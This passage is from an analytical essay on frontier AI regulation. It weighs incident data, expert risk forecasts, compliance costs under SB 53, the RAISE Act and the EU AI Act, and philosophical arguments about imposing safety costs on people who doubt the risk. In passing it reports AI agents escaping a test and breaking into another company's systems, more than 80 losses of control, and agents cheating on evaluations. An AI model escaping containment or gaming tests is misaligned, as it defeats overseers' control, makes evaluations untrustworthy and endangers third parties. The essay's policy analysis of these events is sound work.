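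The incidents do not show that such a failure would cause harm near the statutory threshold. California's complaint also alleges more than 80 losses of control, but that count is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests had no problems. Eighty in a thousand tests would be alarming, but eighty in ten million would be much less so.

Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones, but nobody can extrapolate in the same way from a year of AI incidents to catastrophes. There are too few incidents, and companies keep replacing the models and changing the controls. Doubters have good reason to change their minds if they thought that models would never break out of a test, but not if they expected breakouts that did little damage, which is what has happened so far.

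The breach also makes laboratory tests less reliable as evidence. If agents try to cheat on a test, their score may reflect how well they cheated rather than what they can do.

### How far experts disagree

Trials and incidents do not show how likely a catastrophe is, so lawmakers often turn to expert forecasts. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the median answer about existential risk was 5%, and that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

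A legislator who asks chatbots will get more uniform answers. The same paper found that answers from the middle 90% of AI models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Their agreement adds little evidence, and less than agreement among 241 independent experts would, because the models learned from much of the same human writing.

The next survey in the series, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published in September 2026 but uses answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median estimate had risen to 10% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited replied, and the organizers think staff of frontier companies are probably underrepresented.

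Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to reduce disagreement caused by misunderstanding. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three anonymous rounds. Participants could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes another panel, which answered in May and June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach.

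| Outcome | Deadline | Source | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | None stated | AI Impacts | 10% (median) |
| More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | Saeri and colleagues | 21.5% (mean) |
| Death of more than 10% of humanity because of AI, if AI progress is slow | 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute | 0.08% (median) |
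| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute | 1% (median) |
| An AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute | 62% (median) |

A bill's sponsor could accurately quote a 21.5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and an opponent could accurately quote 0.08%. Much of the gap comes from defining catastrophe differently, as a $100 billion financial loss in the first figure and the death of 800 million people in the second.

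The estimates from Saeri and colleagues are also hard to believe when taken together. Their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% or more. The risks overlap, so the implied total is lower. Even so, legislators should not put these percentages directly into the expected-cost test. Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of expert belief rather than "calibrated real-world frequencies".

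The wording of a survey question can affect forecasts as much as the choice of experts. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and adds that nobody has a track record of predicting general AI.

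The AI experts' 62% estimate in the table is the most relevant to the state laws, whose definition also starts at about 50 deaths. Superforecasters put the chance at 70% and the general public at 35%. AI experts and superforecasters nearly agree on this smaller event, although in the 2022 tournament the experts' median estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely may therefore still expect an event on roughly the scale that SB 53 covers.

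But 62% is not the probability of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it, because the question set the damage at $100 billion, a hundred times the statute's figure, and did not require a frontier model. The forecasters most often expected the damage to come from cyberattacks or from errors in AI systems that run critical infrastructure, and next most often from military systems. Many such events could involve narrow tools that frontier laws do not regulate.

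The estimate also does not show whether a rule would pay for itself, because it does not distinguish a $100 billion loss from a loss of 50 lives. Spread evenly over the years to 2050, the estimate comes to about 4% a year. The illustrative $100 million rule breaks even at an annual risk of 1% if the loss is $100 billion, but it cannot pay for itself if the loss is 50 lives.

A poll taken after the summer shows that AI researchers remained divided. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in early October 2026. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, while nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall. The poll is too small, and too different from earlier surveys, to show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind.

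### The evidence that commenters give regulators

Officials also learn about AI from public comments, which federal agencies generally have to consider before they issue a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines who supplies evidence in these comments and what kind. The researchers selected 40 federal proceedings on AI that had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. They reduced the 13,698 comments from these proceedings to 2,664 by removing very short attachments, duplicates from mass campaigns and unsuitable files.

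An AI model then extracted the citations. When checked against 101 hand-annotated documents, it found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their form. The team sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal citations, government resources and websites, and sorted the commenters into six groups. The team also adjusted for comment length in its statistical models, so that a group would not appear better informed just because it wrote more.

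Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organization. At equal length, trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, and government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited 2.2 to 2.4 times as many. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses. Universities cited research articles roughly eight times as often as businesses did, while businesses relied mostly on websites.

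About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. The groups did not differ reliably in how much they cited preprints. More than half of the commenters cited their own organization's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Those 38 included civil society groups and universities as well as companies and trade associations.

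Tran and colleagues find little sign that businesses use comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. They also argue that the scarcity of citations conflicts with industry's own calls for evidence-based policy. That criticism is fair, but the number of citations is a poor measure of the quality of the evidence. A "website" in this study might be a detailed technical report or a marketing post, and the team did not examine what each citation supported. The team calls civil society groups "honest brokers" because they cite many kinds of sources, but a commenter can cite fifty sources that all favor one side. The comments also concern federal AI policy in general rather than catastrophe.

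Tran and colleagues also cite a finding that may matter more to legislators, because better research will not narrow a political dispute if the opposing sides do not read it. Earlier researchers compared the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties, and found that only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides.

### Which disagreements new data could remove

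Part of the dispute about catastrophe comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Two people who accept both estimates can still disagree about the risk because they expect different rates of progress, and they will find out over the next few years which of them is right. A larger trial with current models would also narrow the dispute about biological weapons, and a count of losses of control that included the number of tests would narrow the dispute about that risk.

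For existential risk from AI, *Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies about 40% of the root disagreements as being about cause and effect and 26% as being about forecasts. Only 11% concern values and 4% definitions. Evidence could in principle reduce the first two types, which make up about two thirds of the total. But some of that evidence would arrive too late, because nobody can observe whether people would keep control of a superintelligent AI until somebody has built one.

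People who agreed about the risk would still disagree about the law. In the AI Impacts survey, half of the researchers put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more, but they split almost evenly on how fast AI should develop. Portfolio reports that 34% preferred faster progress, 34% slower progress and 29% the current pace.

In the novice trial, the estimated effect of AI on a typical task ranges from slightly hindering novices to more than doubling their chance of success. That range proves neither danger nor safety, so two legislators can accept every number in the trial and still vote differently if one requires proof of danger before supporting a rule and the other requires proof of safety before opposing one. A larger trial would narrow the range, but it could not settle whether a needless rule is a worse mistake than a missed danger, which depends on the consequences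 of each.

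## How large the costs are

The harm done by a needless safety rule depends on how much it costs and how far it holds back useful technology. Governments have estimated their own spending and some of the paperwork costs. Advocates on both sides have estimated compliance costs, though often for other kinds of rules. The evidence is weakest for the cost of delay, which could be the largest.

### What governments spend

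Staff of the Assembly's appropriations committee estimated that SB 1047 would cost the state up to $10 million a year, and possibly more, according to California Insider's *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats Up AI Debate*. Amendments at that stage dropped a planned regulatory division, so the version Newsom vetoed might have cost less.

SB 53 looked cheaper. According to an August 2025 analysis for the California Legislature, the Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. Planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute would cost another $2.5 million, but only if the Legislature chose to fund it. The analysis gives no total for court cases or whistleblower enforcement. These estimates come from agencies that would need the money, so the agencies have a reason to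 estimate high.

The August analysis assumed that developers would report incidents to the attorney general, but the final law sends the reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's September analysis repeated the old figures, so there seems to be no cost estimate for the law as enacted.

New York's RAISE Act also seems to have no published fiscal estimate. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the amended act lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, says large frontier developers will fund the office through assessments shared among them. Companies will therefore bear much of this public spending.

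### What developers spend

No company, regulator or independent researcher seems to have published an estimate of what frontier developers spend to comply with SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The closest American estimate is for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. It would have required companies with the most advanced models or computing clusters to report every quarter and answer the department's follow-up questions within 30 days.

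The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total across the companies covered, and it thought there were between zero and 15 of them. Rinehart (2025) calculates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that this comes to 333 hours each if there are 15. At about $100 an hour, the rate California's economists have used for lawyers, each company would pay about $33,000 a year.

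Three trade associations told the department that its estimate was much too low. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, tested the estimate by asking three chatbots to play a compliance officer. Their estimates for the first year were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. He concludes that officials systematically underestimate such costs, but for this rule one of the chatbot estimates was below the official figure and another was close to it. Even 1,140 hours at $395 an hour, the highest contract rate he quotes, would cost only about $450,000.

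He has better evidence that official estimates are unreliable. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of work beyond reporting, including testing, outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system (a company's procedures for checking its own work). The Future Society wanted stricter rules than negotiators were then considering, and its rough calculations used a European Parliament draft, not the final law. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, on San Francisco salaries. The estimated total is about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations, the level at which SB 53 starts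 to apply.

The Future Society describes the cost of compliance for one model as 0.07% of an investment of almost €2 billion. That percentage makes compliance look cheaper than it is, because the investment includes the full price of chips that the company can reuse for other models. The amount in euros, about €1.4 million per model, is more useful. A developer that released three such models a year would spend about €4.2 million on compliance, or close to $5 million.

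A fair estimate would count only the work that a law adds. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, told legislators that the bill's requirements were minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily. The Chamber of Progress replied that the bill demanded an "impractical level of detailed planning" for misuse that might never happen. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in a draft of the code with leading companies' existing commitments and practices. Analysts could use such a comparison to identify which measures are new and estimate their cost.

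The cost of the compulsory audit in Illinois is harder to estimate because few auditors do this work. Before the governor signed the bill, the Center for American Entrepreneurship, which lobbies for startups, objected in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) that nobody had the infrastructure to carry out such audits credibly. The Future Society estimated about €410,000 for outside evaluation of the largest models, but it had to base that figure on the cost of inspections in other regulated industries.

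### Europe's 17% and the 2026 delay

People who think AI rules are expensive often quote a much larger figure, 17% of the cost of an AI system. It comes from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, did with two consultancies for the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the proposed AI Act. The study estimated the cost of meeting the requirements for high-risk systems, which include software that decides school admissions. The 17% figure was for a company that did not already meet any of the requirements.

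Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) claimed that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which Tech Monitor describes as part of a pro-industry think tank. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that he had probably taken 17% of a high forecast for all AI investment. CEPS had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, and the Commission expected 5% to 15%. Using 10% reduces the €31 billion to about €3 billion, before allowing for requirements that companies already meet.

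In his press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller also warned that a small or mid-sized company with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. CEPS suspected that he had added its highest estimate for setting up a quality management system (€330,000) to the cost of a year's maintenance (€71,400). A company that already had a quality management system would not pay the setup cost again for each new product.

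CEPS was defending its own work, but its main correction is right, because the proposed law applied those duties only to high-risk uses. CEPS also accepted that the true costs could be higher or lower than it estimated. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* comments on Mueller's report and also criticizes the Commission's analysis.

Researchers still repeat the disputed numbers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives both the 17% and the €400,000, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) says the Act could account for up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system. Neither number measures the costs for frontier models, because the 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

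The EU's 2026 decision to postpone the high-risk duties, most of which were due that August, can cause the same confusion. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law, the Omnibus, took effect on July 27 and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. These standards turn a law's general requirements into specific engineering ones, and *Making digital regulation work* explains that companies can need six to 12 months to implement a single standard. European standards bodies were planning about 35, and most would not be ready until the end of 2025 or early 2026. The article called for at least 12 more months.

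Supporters of the Omnibus also promised lower costs. The Commission's proposal (copy from the Council of the EU) would centralize oversight of many AI systems and expand the use of regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision. The Commission said that sandboxes and real-world testing would benefit industries such as car making. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who leads the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argued in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* for relief for makers of machinery and medical devices, saying there was "no evidence of harm to warrant tight oversight."

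The delay did not cover the rules for general-purpose models, which the EU had applied since August 2025. The makers of those models have had a code of practice to follow since July 2025, so they were not waiting for the missing standards. Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that the code's safety chapter applies to only five to 15 companies worldwide. The delay suggests that many ordinary businesses could not prepare in time, which is a useful warning for Illinois and its audits, but it is not evidence that frontier developers cannot afford safety work.

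### Why fixed costs weigh most on small firms

Much of a safety program costs about the same whatever the size of the company. Each company has to write the plan only once, and a test takes as long for a small developer as for a large one. A program that cost $5 million a year would take 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, where the state laws' heavier duties begin, and about 0.01% at a company with $47 billion.

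The Future Society also estimates that compliance costs rise more slowly than investment. A model trained with 10^26 operations requires about 33 times the investment of one trained with 10^24, but the compliance cost less than doubles, from about €820,000 to €1.4 million.

A large company may therefore gain from a rule that costs it money, if the rule costs its smaller rivals proportionately more. This is a strong argument against laws that apply to everyone, but a weaker one against laws that exempt small developers. Exempt companies can still be harmed indirectly. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, opposed the RAISE Act partly for this reason, arguing that developers would stop releasing large open models in New York and that startups would lose tools they depend on.

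The total depends even more on how many companies a rule covers. California's economists estimated that a new privacy rule would take each business 120 hours in the first year, at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. If all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to comply, they would pay $354 million in total. Fifteen frontier developers doing the same work would pay about $100,000 in total.

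Many of the largest estimates of AI regulation's cost are for broad rules. Rinehart (2025), in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, used four chatbots to estimate that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, would cost individual companies $2 million to $6 million over ten years. The bill's definitions were so broad that a state agency warned they might cover Excel workbooks. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes an estimate that assumes comprehensive AI rules nationwide, modeled on Colorado's AI law. A legislator cannot use either estimate as the cost of a law on frontier models.

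### Delay and products that never appear

Joshua Levine argues in *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation*, a 2025 paper for the Cato Institute, that the largest costs of regulation are invisible. The opportunity cost of a choice is whatever people give up by making it. Levine counts the cost of administering a rule, the output lost in the short run, and the products that never appear because the rule discouraged someone from trying to make them. He does not estimate what rules for frontier developers would cost.

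Levine's main evidence is the gap between American and European technology companies. The seven largest American ones are together worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU, and in 2023 American startups received 165% more venture capital than European ones. He considers Europe's habit of regulating new technologies in advance "a key culprit". But Europe and the United States also differ in their capital markets and languages, among other things, and his figures do not separate the effect of regulation from these other differences.

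The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, is a better test because it is one rule with a known starting date. Levine says it was particularly hard on startups, while large companies could absorb the cost. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The high price of regulating AI* says several studies associate the regulation with fewer new apps and more concentrated markets. This evidence does not apply well to the state frontier laws, because the privacy law did its damage by imposing fixed costs on a very large number of small businesses, which SB 53 and its successors mostly do not cover.

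Levine's argument is stronger where it relies on his view that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that improves production in many industries, as electricity did. A rule that delays one company's model also delays everyone who would have built on that model, so a rule for a few developers can still have wide effects.

If a new model were worth $10 billion a year more to its users than the one it replaces, each week of delay would cost them about $190 million, or 38 times the cost of the $5 million program. The cost of delay would be much lower if a competitor released something similar in the meantime, or if the developer ran the safety tests while it was still finishing the product.

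Levine is most concerned about rules that require approval before a company alters a model or uses it for a new task. SB 53 has no such requirement. SB 1047 would have been more likely to cause delay because it imposed duties before training and release. Apparently, no one has published a measurement of how much any of the state laws has delayed a model.

### Companies that leave and laws that differ

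A cost estimate for SB 1047 illustrates how little anyone knows about whether companies would move. *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which Encina Advisors wrote for a foundation linked to the California Chamber of Commerce, concluded that "substantial portions" of the state's AI industry would close or leave because of uncertainty about liability. Encina argued that startups could not be sure they fell below the bill's $100 million threshold, and that established companies might be unable to affirm that their models posed no unreasonable risk.

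Encina Advisors admitted that the loss was difficult to quantify and did not estimate it. Instead it described what California could lose, including $1.86 billion a year in state income tax from 111,259 workers. The official category for those workers covers research in engineering and the physical and life sciences, so many of them have no connection to AI. Its study also gives the rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32%, but it is 132%. CalChamber, which was leading the business coalition against the bill, repeated the error when it publicized the study in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024).

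The veto meant nobody could test the prediction. Moving to another state would achieve less now that New York and Illinois have similar laws.

Companies also complain that state laws differ and that each one adds work. At a discussion in May 2026, a Cato researcher warned that a "patchwork" of laws could disrupt innovation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). That debate covered laws on discrimination, workplace surveillance, deepfakes and privacy, which vary a great deal.

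The frontier laws vary much less because they share a template. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the template as the basis of a de facto national standard, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the laws together as a coherent compliance regime. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that the state laws share their core priorities with approaches abroad, so developers can probably reuse some of their compliance work there.

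California's and New York's rules still differ, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York requires incident reports within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, requires developers to register, and can fine repeat offenders $3 million instead of $1 million. A company that is ready to report within 72 hours can also meet California's deadline, so the extra work is probably modest. It could grow if New York's new office uses its power to write rules that other states do not share.

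### The cost of not regulating

Leaving frontier developers unregulated also has costs, and the estimates of them are even poorer. No one seems to have published even the total cost of the investigations and official inquiries that followed the Hugging Face breach.

Only the harm that a rule would have prevented counts as a cost of not regulating. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the agents broke out, and it did not stop them. Supporters of stricter rules can argue that independent testing would have done better, but they would need evidence for that.

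Lost public trust is another possible cost. People who see AI companies lose control of their models may use the technology less and demand heavier laws than they would have accepted before. On the other side, Levine warns that lawmakers who treat a new technology as an adversary damage trust between government and industry. Both effects are plausible, but neither side has measured the effect it describes, so a legislator has no basis for adding a figure for trust to the calculation.

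We can still roughly estimate the cost of a law like SB 53. If 15 developers each spent $5 million a year and the state spent $2 million, the total would be $77 million a year, somewhat less than the $100 million assumed for the illustrative rule. If the law removed 10% of the risk of a $100 billion disaster, it would break even at an annual disaster probability of about 0.8%. But if it also delayed one valuable model by a week each year, at the $190 million assumed above, the total would rise to about $270 million and the break-even probability to 2.7%.

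## Whether people who doubt a risk may be made to pay for guarding against it

On those rough figures, a law like SB 53 is worth the money to someone who puts the annual risk of a $100 billion disaster at 2% and a waste of money to someone who puts it at 0.1%, but it binds them both. Even if the risk really is 2%, that alone doesn't settle whether the state may make the person who estimated 0.1% pay.

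### Two complaints

The doubter complains that she has to pay for protection she thinks worthless, although nobody has shown her evidence that she finds convincing.

People who worry about AI complain that its developers put them in danger without asking them. Daily Maverick quotes Tristan Harris, who campaigns against unchecked AI, as saying that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent."

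Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests sorting people by whether they face a risk, benefit from it or decide about it. One person can have several of these roles. Without a safety law, AI developers decide and profit while everyone faces the risk. A law gives the decision to legislators, and developers and their customers pay much of its cost. Someone who doubts the risk also faces it if she turns out to be wrong, so the law protects her too, but she objects that this protection is worth less than it costs her.

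### Preventing harm to others

John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. AI safety laws pass this test easily because they restrain developers to protect other people. The test would rule out a law that made someone who doubts the risk build a shelter for her own use.

Mill also thought a definite risk of damage could justify interference, but he did not think every risk justified every restriction. His example was poison, which people buy for innocent purposes as well as for murder. He would let the state require sellers to label it and to record who bought it and why. But he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. His distinction resembles the one between requiring AI developers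 to report what they are building and requiring them to get a license before they build it.

Someone who doubts the risk may object that she is only a customer or a taxpayer and endangers nobody. Mill held that everyone who enjoys society's protection owes a fair share of the cost of defending its members from injury. His principle justifies making her pay if the danger is real, but a legislature can't use it to decide whether the danger is real.

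### Nozick on risk and compensation

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a libertarian defense of a minimal state, gives less support than might be expected to people who object to paying for protection against a risk they doubt. Nozick asks how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it on someone no longer violates that person's rights. He considers allowing risks whose expected harm falls below some limit. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so the tradition offers no principled reason to disregard small expected harms.

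A theory based on rights cannot forbid all risks. Nozick points out that mines and trains may endanger a passerby as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough chambers. People allow mines and trains but forbid the game because only the mines and trains are valuable. Even a theory based on rights therefore has to consider what a risky activity is good for, so it cannot avoid the argument about AI's benefits.

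Nozick's better-known proposal is that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must sometimes compensate those they restrain. An epileptic who drives might never hurt anyone. Forbidding him to drive puts him at a serious disadvantage in a society that depends on cars, so the people who gain safety should compensate him, for example by paying for taxis. But Nozick denies that neighbors must compensate a factory owner when they forbid a dangerous manufacturing process. The owner can earn a living in other ways, and losing the most profitable option does not leave him worse off than people normally are.

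A frontier developer resembles the factory owner much more than the driver. SB 53 leaves the developer free to build and sell models, so under Nozick's principle it has no claim to compensation for the cost of a safety plan. If the factory owner has no claim, customers who pay more for a safer product seem to have none either. A ban on frontier training might be different, because Nozick thinks people should perhaps compensate someone who has no other way to earn a living.

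Nozick also asks how anyone may impose risks on people they could not compensate. "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?" he writes. No AI company could pay for a $10 trillion disaster, which supports the worried person's case. But Nozick does not conclude that the state should forbid every risk that a person could not pay for, because that would outlaw so many ordinary acts that the society would hardly be free.

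Nozick admits that he has not worked out the details of his principle of compensation. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's larger project fails at every step. The examples of the driver and the factory are persuasive without that project, though, and a person can accept both without being a libertarian.

### When one person may put another at risk

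Negligence law accepts that people will impose some risk on one another. It rests on the idea that this is an unavoidable part of social life, as Waisman, in *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual*, explains. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts closer to the worried person's position. He thinks everyone has a right not to face risks that others create, unless something outweighs that right. He then tries out five conditions under which it would be acceptable to expose someone to a risk:

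1. A greater benefit outweighs the risk, whoever receives the benefit.
2. A greater benefit to the exposed person outweighs the risk.
3. Either the second condition holds, or several people face the same risk under a system whose benefits to the exposed person outweigh it.
4. The risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.
5. The risk is part of such a system, and the system is equitable.

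Hansson rejects the first condition because it lets some people profit by endangering others. The second would let any one person stop all car traffic, because strangers' driving endangers her without benefiting her. The third allows driving because people may impose on others the same risk that others impose on them. The fourth also allows people to exchange different risks, as when two people each live near a factory whose products the other uses. Hansson settles on the fifth because the fourth would still permit a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

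The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, comes closest to the first condition, because it weighs a model's total expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. Hansson's fifth condition is much stricter. Developers would have to show that the people who face the risk get a fair share of the benefits, including people in poor countries who may never use the model. The usual defense of AI development fails to show this because it relies on total benefits.

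The same reasoning can be used to answer the doubter, although Hansson applies it to risks, not costs. Nobody values every protection the state provides. The doubter pays for some that she considers pointless, but other people pay for some that she wants and they do not, and she may well gain overall. This answer works only if each rule is fairly cheap and the same people do not lose every time. If all Americans shared the cost of the illustrative $100 million rule equally, each would pay about 30 cents a year. For the $500 billion rule, each would pay about $1,500, and it would not be enough to tell the doubter that everyone pays for some protections they do not want.

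Hansson also explains why neither person can insist on consent. If everyone had to agree to each risk, anyone could veto someone else's driving a car or lighting a coal fire. The worried person could veto every new model, and if imposing costs also required consent, the doubter could veto every safety rule.

### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a way to compare the two complaints. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. He tests a principle by comparing the strongest objection any one person has to it with the strongest objection any one person has to the alternatives, so different people's small objections cannot be added up to outweigh one person's large one.

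This seems to settle the matter in the worried person's favor, since he could lose his life while the doubter loses 30 cents. But he will probably not lose his life, and Scanlon's followers disagree about how to account for that. Aaron James's *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) sets out the dilemma. Most public policies become hard to justify if people may object on the basis of what actually happens to them, because almost all policies leave someone worse off. But if people may object only on the basis of what they could expect beforehand, it is unclear how the test differs from cost-benefit analysis.

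The figures for the illustrative rule support the second half of the dilemma. At $11.8 million a life, 30 cents is a fair price for removing about a one in 39 million chance of death. A rule that cuts the risk by 10% removes that much when the annual chance of a disaster that would kill everyone is about one in four million, the same threshold as in the cost-benefit calculation. Fried (2015) is harsher in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concluding that many contractualist principles amount to adding up costs and benefits under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to everyday risks.

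If we discount the worried person's objection by its probability, we have to decide whose probability to use. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* favors objective risk over epistemic risk, which depends on what people know. Using objective risk would prevent either side from winning by being more frightened or more confident. But no one can measure the objective risk of an AI catastrophe, so legislators would still have to rely on disputed estimates.

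Scanlon's test is more useful for identifying who has the strongest objection. For a heavy rule, that may be a patient who dies because the rule delayed a medicine, and her objection is as serious as that of someone who dies in a catastrophe. A duty to publish a safety plan is unlikely to cause such a death. European law ranks interests in a similar way. Druzin and colleagues cite a ruling in which an EU court interpreted precaution as giving health, safety and the environment precedence over economic interests. This ranking helps when a rule would only cost money, but not when it could also cause deaths.

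### Reasons that the state may give

Whether the state may enforce a law also depends on the reasons it can offer to people who disagree. John Rawls thought that reasonable people will always disagree about important moral and political issues because the issues are complex and people's experiences differ. He called these sources of disagreement the burdens of judgment, as *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) explains. Citizens who accept these burdens still have to make laws together, so Rawls gave them a duty of civility. *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes this as a duty to justify their political positions by a conception of justice they share rather than by their own religion or philosophy.

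Such justifications, called public reasons, may rely on common sense and on the methods and conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". The wish to avoid a pandemic is clearly a public reason. A 5% chance of human extinction is less clearly one, because the science behind that estimate is controversial.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and that officials owe the public an explanation of any probability they act on. They think this explanation matters most when a policy places heavy burdens on people and some bear more than others. Their example is restricting the open release of AI models, which would require people who benefit from open models to give them up because of a speculative risk. When the stakes are lower, they think it is less important to satisfy every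 reasonable person.

They are right that a number alone is not enough. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, an AI expert near the top of the range put the probability of extinction at least 100 times higher than a superforecaster near the bottom did. A legislator who quotes either estimate has not given the other side a reason to agree.

But legislators have other facts that both sides can check. AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. Many researchers who know the technology well think a catastrophe is possible, and nobody can reliably rule it out. These facts are a public reason to buy cheap protection, but they do not justify an expensive rule, because its value depends on the disputed probability of catastrophe.

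An example in Hansson's 2004 paper shows how ordinary this reasoning is. He opens a revolver, checks it carefully and concludes that it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can sensibly refuse, even though a moment earlier he would have said he knew it was unloaded. People demand more certainty when a mistake would be fatal, and a doubter presumably does too. The example does not extend to costly precautions, because leaving a trigger alone costs nothing.

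Rawls applied the full demand of public reason only to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. He gave pollution laws as an example of ordinary matters that mostly fall outside it. A duty to report AI incidents looks like an ordinary matter too, but a power to nationalize a company's model comes closer to the fundamental questions.

Gerald Gaus set a stricter standard in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) and related work. He argued that the state may impose a rule only if each member of the public has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer it to having no rule. These reasons can differ from person to person, but they must be the ones a person would have after thinking adequately, so nobody can veto a rule out of stubbornness or because of a plain mistake.

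A thoughtful doubter could still defeat many safety rules under Gaus's standard. If she reasonably believes that a rule that costs $100 million prevents only $10 million of expected harm, she has reason to prefer no rule, unless the rule benefits her in some other way. Gaus can answer that people often need some common rule so badly that they should accept one they dislike. That answer works for property or traffic, where having no rule would be terrible for everyone, but not for AI catastrophes, because the doubter thinks having no rule is fine. Gaus's standard also lets a single reasonable holdout block a law that protects everyone else.

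### Whether having no law needs justification

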